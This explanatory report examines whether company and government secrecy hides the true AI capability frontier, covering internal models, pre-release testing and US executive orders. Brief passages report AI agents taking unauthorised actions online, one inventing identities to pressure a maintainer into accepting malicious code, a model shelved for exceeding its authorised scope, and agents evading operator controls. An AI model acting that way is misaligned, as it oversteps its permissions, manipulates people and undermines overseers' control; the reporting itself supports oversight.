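# Does secret government access to advanced AI models hide how capable AI has become?

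## Who can see a frontier model, and when

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and each finishes training a model some time before the public can use it. In the meantime, the company's staff work with the model, and by 2026 government agencies and selected customers often did too. Part of what they learn reaches the public in a system card, the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The rest stays with the company or becomes a government secret.

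The capability frontier is the best performance that any existing model can reach, whether or not the public knows about the model. The public frontier is the best performance of models available to people outside the developer and its chosen partners. If the gap between the two is large, legislators, researchers and citizens who judge AI by the products they can try will underestimate it. People disagree about how large the gap is and how much of it comes from government secrecy rather than ordinary commercial practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed pre-release testing among the subjects outsiders lack information about.

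### The circles of access

A developer's staff see a frontier model first. They try unfinished versions, read internal test scores and can run the model without the filters applied to customers. They also use AI more heavily than most outsiders could afford to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents (models that write and run programs on their own) a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. People who use a model that heavily probably learn things about it that a short test would miss.

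Government testers get access next, if the company allows it, and private evaluators often work at the same stage. The UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (a US nonprofit that measures AI capabilities) all tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in the autumn of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

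Trusted partners are organisations that a developer allows to use a model before, or instead of, the general public. Only security customers that OpenAI has approved can use GPT-6 Cyber, which during tests turned up 81 serious flaws in Firefox that nobody had known about, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said it would widen access through a "broader trusted access program".

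A fourth circle consists of soldiers, analysts and officials who work on classified networks, which are government computer systems approved for secret information and separated from the public internet. Software needs a security approval, known as accreditation, before it may run there. An analyst might therefore have a model that the public has never seen, or one older than those the public can use.

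The public usually gets access last, and its version may differ from the one partners get. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can use Fable 5.2. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which Hindustan Times, citing Anthropic, describes as the same underlying model. The two differ in their safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving help it is able to give. A subscriber may therefore have the newest model but no way to find out how well it can break into a computer.

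### The agencies and their names

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its current name in 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the centre wrote with the company Scale AI, which used them to evaluate roughly 30 frontier models. Scale keeps the questions secret to make the measurement more accurate, because models score misleadingly well on tests that were in their training data.

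The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence service, which collects foreign communications and protects the government's own sensitive systems. NIST routinely publishes standards, while most of the NSA's work is classified, so it matters which of the two runs a test. They also work together. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISSI wrote ten voluntary practices with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, for cases where an AI agent evades its operator's controls during training or testing.

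The British counterpart, UK AISI, is part of the government's science and technology department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. It publishes some of its results.

"Super intelligence" in the American names is the government's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". A 2026 presidential order told executive agencies to use the new term, or "SI", in official communications and in documents that no statute governs, according to ExecutiveGov. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at nearly everything. A US government document about SI may concern an ordinary chatbot, so the term alone is not evidence that the government has anything stronger.

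### Classification, trade secrets and contracts

Governments can classify information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, let US officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret, depending on whether they expected its release to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The order covered only information that the government owned or controlled, or that was produced by or for it. Readers need a clearance and a reason to know, and leaking classified information can lead to a prison sentence. A company's model does not become classified merely because it is powerful, but an agency's test results on it can be classified. Officials have also classified the level of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409.

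US law protects a company's information as a trade secret if the information has economic value because competitors lack it and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The company doesn't need anyone's permission to keep the secret, and usually doesn't need permission to publish it. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract that binds only the people who sign it, and the usual penalty for a breach is a lawsuit.

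In practice, these secrecy rules overlap. If a developer gives an agency its internal scores as confidential business information, US law forbids officials from disclosing them, even if they are not classified. Outsiders often cannot tell which rule is keeping information from them.

Sometimes the reason for withholding information is on record. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), received data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Anthropic had the right to strike out non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to withhold what "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy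 was commercial. METR kept the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings relied on the redacted material.

### What a secret can cover

Secrecy can cover a model's existence, its abilities or its use. A model's existence is hidden when a company has trained it and works with it in-house before any announcement (an undisclosed model). Its abilities are hidden when people know its name but have not seen certain test results, or when safeguards stop them from trying those abilities themselves. Its use is hidden when outsiders don't know who runs it or for what purpose. A familiar model with published scores could do secret work on a classified network for years. This would not affect the public's estimate of AI capability, but the public's estimate of the risk might be badly wrong.

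"Obscured" is also ambiguous. It can mean that information is delayed, as with METR, which publishes its measurement of a model only once the model is public. It can mean that details are missing, as in the Anthropic assessment, which was released with its main conclusion but without much of the support. Or it can mean that the overall picture is wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could plausibly believe progress had been steady apart from a single jump, and that METR's data on internal models rule this out. The measured difference is smaller than his argument suggests. A system card had put the acceleration of Anthropic's progress at 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 after adding unreleased models, according to Infobae, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that easily includes the older figure.

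### From a delay to a gap

Suppose that the public always sees the frontier as it stood some time ago. The distance between the capability frontier and the public frontier is then the delay multiplied by the rate of progress:

gap = delay × rate of progress

The gap between private and public AI capability opens because developers train better models while a finished one waits for release. It also depends on what other companies have released. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, a 30-day hold on one company's model does not reduce the capability available to the public.

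One measure of the rate of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI says it combines at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen standardised tests. Globaia, which charts the index, says Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the differences between scores are meaningful. It adds that scores shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index. GPT-5 came out about fourteen months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared.

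The other measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model should have a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AISI, May 2026) put it at 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires an 80% chance of success. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/4 during a delay of *m* months.

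| Delay | Index gap at 14 points a year | Index gap at 28 points a year | Horizon factor, doubling every 4 months | Horizon factor, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 months | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 14 | 28 | 8 | 3.3 |

With the four-month doubling, if the best public model had a horizon of two hours, a model two months ahead could handle tasks of just under three hours, and a model a year ahead could handle tasks of sixteen hours. A 30-day delay is worth about 1.2 points on the index, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is 159 to 165. Consecutive delays add up, so if undisclosed models are two months ahead, as one estimate suggests, a 30-day government test would bring the total to about three months, or 3.5 points.

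Newer results for public models support the rate of 14 points a year. Epoch's record score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, or just under 15 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which fits about the same trend. But the rate has changed before, and Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. It may have changed again inside Anthropic, where METR estimates that progress in October 2026 was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The 28-point column therefore doubles the 14-point rate, which is only a rough way of applying one company's speed-up to the whole field.

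The four-month doubling is harder to check. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

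Horizons on benchmark tasks also overstate what models can do in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that company data on real work show far shorter horizons, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. He is right that the horizons are shorter, since OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. But the same data fit the growth trend better at a lower success rate. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the length of task they could manage at that rate more than doubled in seven months. The seven-month column is probably the safer guide to real work. A high index score does not guarantee usefulness either. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI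 Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried it and five other models on Epoch's own office tasks, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These figures are all averages, but progress comes in jumps. On 7 October 2025, an observer two months behind the record would have missed 0.3 points, the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. On 11 December, after Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro came out, the same observer would have missed 4.8 points, twice the average in the table. Jumps also make the rate of progress hard to estimate. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by the GitHub user hugobowne, summarises an Anthropic analysis in which the company's progress sped up by 1.9 times or 4.3 times, depending on which model was treated as the turning point.

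A single index number also averages across subjects. Lee shows that GPT-6 Astra led the index overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A model that a company withholds because of its hacking skill may be only two points ahead on the index but much further ahead at hacking.

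## Models that only their developers use

After training a frontier model, a company still has weeks of work to do before it can sell the model. In that time, according to America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, engineers teach the model to refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve its performance on important tasks.

Other models stay internal because their developers never meant to sell them. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that its staff had a model called Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5, and that it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

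A developer may also hold a model back because it could do harm. Fortune (2026) obtained a draft announcement in which Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it planned to give defenders early access. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

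Competition can shorten or lengthen the time a company keeps a new model to itself. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck notes that OpenAI finished pretraining (the long first stage of training) GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. He doubts that OpenAI could hold back a leading model for that long now that its lead has shrunk. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected that a company whose model speeds up AI research would have a reason to keep it from rivals and use it to pull further ahead. Buck agrees that this could happen once one company has a secure lead. In 2026 no company clearly had one, since OpenAI and Anthropic led in different subjects.

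### What staff do with it

Much of the work that staff give internal models is on other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from the companies' own publications. OpenAI's researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its own development and reported a fourfold average gain in productivity. They also used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic tasks and data generation.

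The America First Policy Institute cites a larger figure from Anthropic, whose staff produced eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025. METR's figure for the company's overall acceleration is much lower, at 1.9, so most of the extra code apparently either didn't speed up progress or contributed less per line.

The model that staff use may also behave differently from the product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request and often use in research. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. A customer using the same underlying model would have none of these permissions, so they would learn little about how the model behaves with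 them.

### The two-month estimate

In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute wrote that, as of early 2026, undisclosed models at top AI companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier. It gave no calculation and did not list the models it had compared. Its example was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. That gap is twice the institute's estimate, and o3 was no longer an undisclosed model during those months.

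Veterans of Donald Trump's first administration founded the institute in 2021. *Under the Radar* praises the AI policies of his second administration and asks it to get the government either access to undisclosed models or regular reports on them. The institute therefore has a reason to want readers to worry about the gap. Its claim of two months is not extravagant, though, and someone with different aims made a similar estimate.

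Buck guessed that a job inside a frontier AI company would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the median guess among the company staff he asked was similar. But he was valuing all private information that might help make AI go well, and he ranked knowledge of how companies train models to be safe above knowledge of what the models can do. He thought employees no longer learned about capabilities much sooner than outsiders. His guess therefore only weakly supports the institute's figure.

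Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that, in Anthropic's August figures, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on the company's in-house version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not bother to give it a full set of general skills. Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Two months is a reasonable guess at the lead, but no published measurement establishes it.

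### How long the gaps have been

The dates of individual models are more certain than any estimate of the average. The table below measures time from the earliest dated sign of each model, which might be the end of pretraining, the start of outside testing or a public announcement.

| Model | Start of the clock | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended, about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
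| o1 | An early version existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| GPT-4o | Outside testing began, early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, about early March 2026 | Public got a filtered successor, Fable 5, in June 2026 | About 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's public warning, 7 August 2026 | Rollout began 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
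| Model 2 | In use by 15 July 2026 | None planned | No end date |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | First announced result, 8 September 2026 | Still unreleased on 31 October 2026 | At least 53 days |

Some of these gaps overstate the public's disadvantage, because developers keep improving a model while they hold it. The system that OpenAI had in November 2023, known from rumours as Q*, was probably weaker than the o1 it sold ten months later. Other gaps are minimums. OpenAI's staff must have had Astra before 7 August, when, according to Reuters, the company warned that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The date for GPT-4o comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which cautions that many developers never say how long outside testing lasted.

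With Mythos Preview, the gap between what Anthropic's staff and the public could use later closed for most abilities but not for hacking. Staff had used the model for about a month when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The public got Fable 5 in June, but its filters detect hacking requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Mythos 5, which doesn't have the filters, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing exploits.

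The mathematics model became famous although no one outside OpenAI could use it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on 6 October with more results from what the company called an "internal frontier model". According to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026), there were 722 manuscripts in 372 families, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Outsiders could read the proofs but could not give the model their own problems.

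GPT-6.1 Astra is not in the table because OpenAI cancelled its release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a public launch planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Seven weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. If the later model was at least as capable, the public got access to that level of capability about a month later than planned. In July, OpenAI had also revealed an internal model for long-horizon tasks, but only after incidents had occurred.

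Buck expects competition to shorten the wait in the near term. The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now give their strongest models to selected partners first. Both may be right. The seven- and ten-month waits date from before 2025, whereas the public had something close to Mythos Preview within about three months. But the public still did not have that model's hacking ability, and it may never get Model 2.

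### What regulators cannot see

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They predicted in 2025 that the strongest systems would appear inside companies first and that some might never be used anywhere else, as Anthropic now intends for Model 2. They found no public evidence on whether companies checked such models less carefully than their products.

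They also read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. An official might therefore have the authority to ask about an internal model without knowing that it exists.

Kwon and Casper point out that customers, researchers, journalists and rivals scrutinize the models a company sells, whether the company likes it or not, but cannot do the same for models used only inside the company. Regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined would let officials demand a company's code, data and models, but officials would first have to know which company to investigate. By contrast, the nuclear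 industry has government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans before they test a drug on people.

A product usually has a version number and a launch date, but staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, so an assessment may be out of date within weeks. The EU's rules require a new assessment after a material change in capabilities, but Kwon and Casper note that the developer decides what counts as material. California and New York require summaries about internal use, but not the underlying test data.

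Anthropic's reporting has the same weakness. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the company's policy commits it to a public risk report every three to six months, which covers internal models when Anthropic decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that the February 2026 report made its case about automated research for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By about early March, staff were using Mythos Preview, which was far stronger. The August report did cover Model 2, but it described the situation on 15 July and came out on 14 August, the same day as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

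The US government has a similar problem. The America First Policy Institute points out that testing under Executive Order 14409 applies to models that a company plans to release. The order also provides for talks about models still under development, but does not make clear whether officials may test them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The leaked text of its letter named only those two models. The institute reads this to mean that an employee who lost access to Mythos 5 could still have used a stronger successor that the government knew little about.

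### Company secrecy compared with classification

These cases support the view that companies, not governments, hide most of the frontier. Officials cannot classify models they have not seen, and the institute's main complaint is that officials have not seen these. Developers decided when to release every model in the table. If a two-month company lead and a 30-day government test run one after the other, company decisions account for two-thirds of the wait. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and both the model and the controls were public knowledge.

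However, a list compiled from public sources could not include a model whose existence was classified. Counting months of delay also misses test results an agency classifies after a model's release. The comparison therefore shows who causes the known delays but cannot rule out a secret government system.

Developers often advertise their unreleased models, which complicates the concern about company secrecy. A record score can attract customers, investors and researchers months before the model goes on sale. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) warned that systems well ahead of public ones "remain hidden inside corporate labs", but its opening example was an OpenAI model whose gold-medal performance in a mathematics competition was already public. The o3 announcement also affected policy. In January 2025, three months before o3's release, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International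 AI Safety Report, added a note to the finished report saying that the o3 results were evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate.

Developers now announce results very quickly. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that OpenAI's model produced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are, on 16 October 2026, and a major proof about the behaviour of waves two days later. OpenAI announced both on 26 October. Within ten days of the first result, anyone who followed the news could know roughly how good the model was at mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* used the model's results to show how badly people had underestimated AI.

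Companies choose what to advertise, though. OpenAI kept quiet about o1 for most of a year, and the public learned of Mythos from a leak on 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic published the system card. A developer has less to gain from publicising a model's failures, or a research method that rivals could copy. Selective publicity can also make a model look better than it is. OpenAI chose which of its mathematical results to publish, so readers cannot tell how often the model succeeds on problems of a given difficulty.

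The published results are also hard to check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes paper did not match its formal version, which was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Hansen thinks the formal version probably does contain a solution. OpenAI also says its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it has given the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. They want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

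## How governments test models before release

In the United States, officials see unreleased frontier models by agreement with their developers. The government signed its first formal agreements in August 2024, through the Commerce Department. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second channel, in which the NSA judges models' hacking ability against a secret standard.

### The Commerce Department's agreements

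On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring capabilities and reducing risks, and the institute meant to work with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The institute therefore depended on the companies' continued goodwill.

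The institute, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had renegotiated the two older deals to match instructions from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The emphasis had moved from safety research to national security. One stated purpose of the new agreements was to give the government a clear understanding of international AI competition. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* links the timing to officials' alarm at the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos.

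By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. This is the strongest public evidence that US officials have seen capabilities before the public did. The total averages about two evaluations a month since the first agreements, but NIST did not break it down, so many of the tests could have been of models already available to the public.

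Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests, and they gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, so Commerce Department tests could produce results that the public would never see even before the NSA had a formal role.

CAISI has had little money and frequent changes of leadership. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how the government hired and fired one director within days in April and how the next resigned after a few months, and it gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year. In November, the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director. Even with the right to test a model, such an agency may learn less about it than the developer's own staff.

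### Britain's access

UK AISI has about eight times CAISSI's budget, based on Associated Press figures. Like CAISSI, it gets access to models through agreements with companies. Microsoft signed one similar to its American agreement, according to Reuters, and Anthropic let the institute test Claude Fable 5.2 before release.

The institute examines how a model behaves during a task as well as how skilled it is. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* describes the most serious case, in which an agent invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. A benchmark that scored only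 hacking skill could miss this behaviour, because skill doesn't show whether an agent stays within its instructions.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which covers early access, gave three officials 60 days to build the system: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA's director) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the head of CISA). The Commerce Department, which had signed all the earlier agreements, has only a consulting role.

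The officials' first task was to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can decide whether a company learns its own model's result.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order is loosely worded, but read strictly, "such a determination" refers to where the threshold lies, not whether a given model has crossed it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes the director as deciding which models cross it, while Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order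 as giving the director both decisions.

Developers can voluntarily take part in three ways. They can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered model. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Many summaries omit this distinction. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, for example, describes a 30-day period before publication. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner and gets the model first. The order sets no limit on how long the chosen companies may then have the model before its public release.

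The developer picks the planned release date, so it determines when the 30 days end. If the NSA found something alarming on the last day, the order would give it no power to extend the preview. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that the government has no veto and that companies still decide when to launch.

The last paragraph of Section 3 bars anyone from reading the section as authority for a compulsory licence or permit. News reports often call this a prohibition on mandatory licensing, but it leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers in the same month to restrict who could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A company also could not sue on the basis of the order, because Section 5 states that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States.

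### From 90 days to 30

The administration argued over the order for weeks. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported in May that the White House seemed to prefer the intelligence agencies as lead testers, and cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the job. The final order largely settled the dispute in the NSA's favour on testing for hacking ability. It did not cancel CAISI's agreements, and WilmerHale advised companies that already had one to work out how it fit with the new arrangement.

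Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Under that draft, the government would have asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), which cites Politico and mentions reports that technology executives had objected. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

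If Sacks is right, the preview fits within the weeks a company already spends preparing a finished model for sale, so it does not keep the model from the public any longer. A 90-day preview would often have lasted longer than that preparation.

### The unpublished framework

The officials met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, notes that the White House also did not disclose when companies would start using the framework.

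In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. Outsiders had wanted these answers from the framework, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework is not classified, so the White House could publish the procedure and keep the test questions secret.

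In early August the White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose underlying parameters anyone can download and modify. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. The case for testing before release is arguably stronger for open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a hosted model or tighten its filters after release but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The exclusion leaves a gap in the government's knowledge, but it does not widen the difference between what officials and the public know, since officials get no preview of these models through the programme.

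Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One cautions that "access" could mean using a model through the developer's own service, running a copy on a government system, or receiving one for security tests. Kosiba did not name the companies he was talking to or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. His remarks were evidence of what the NSA wanted, but did not establish that the 30-day programme was running.

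Since October the White House has brought AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has taken over the White House's AI portfolio, which includes broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. Others feared that officials would soften or suppress its findings to please the industry.

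### What the order leaves out

The 30-day period applies only when a release is planned, so it excludes internal models such as Anthropic's Model 2. A company could still ask officials whether such a model counts as covered, but it has little reason to.

Two later initiatives partly address internal models. On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that evade control. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they are aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that are not public. The practices ask companies to report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and to tell the public "where appropriate". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that an incident counts only if nobody, including an attacker,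 instructed the agent to do what it did. Officials could therefore learn about an internal model this way only if it misbehaved, the company noticed, and the company chose to tell them, so a powerful model that followed instructions would not be reported.

The other initiative is the White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to monitoring their models' capabilities during training and after deployment, so it covers internal models. It also covers biological and chemical threats. But Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. The reports go to auditors chosen by the companies and to committees of their boards. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this flexibility but criticises the accord for leaving unclear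 when, and on what grounds, the government could step in. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The order covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. Other parts of the government still test for such risks. CAISI's chemistry benchmark with Scale AI measures how much a model would help a novice with questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop reports that the best models answered about 67% of the questions accurately, and that models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. These results are useful evidence about safeguards,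 but CAISI is small and has no permanent head, and the intelligence agencies concentrate on cyber.

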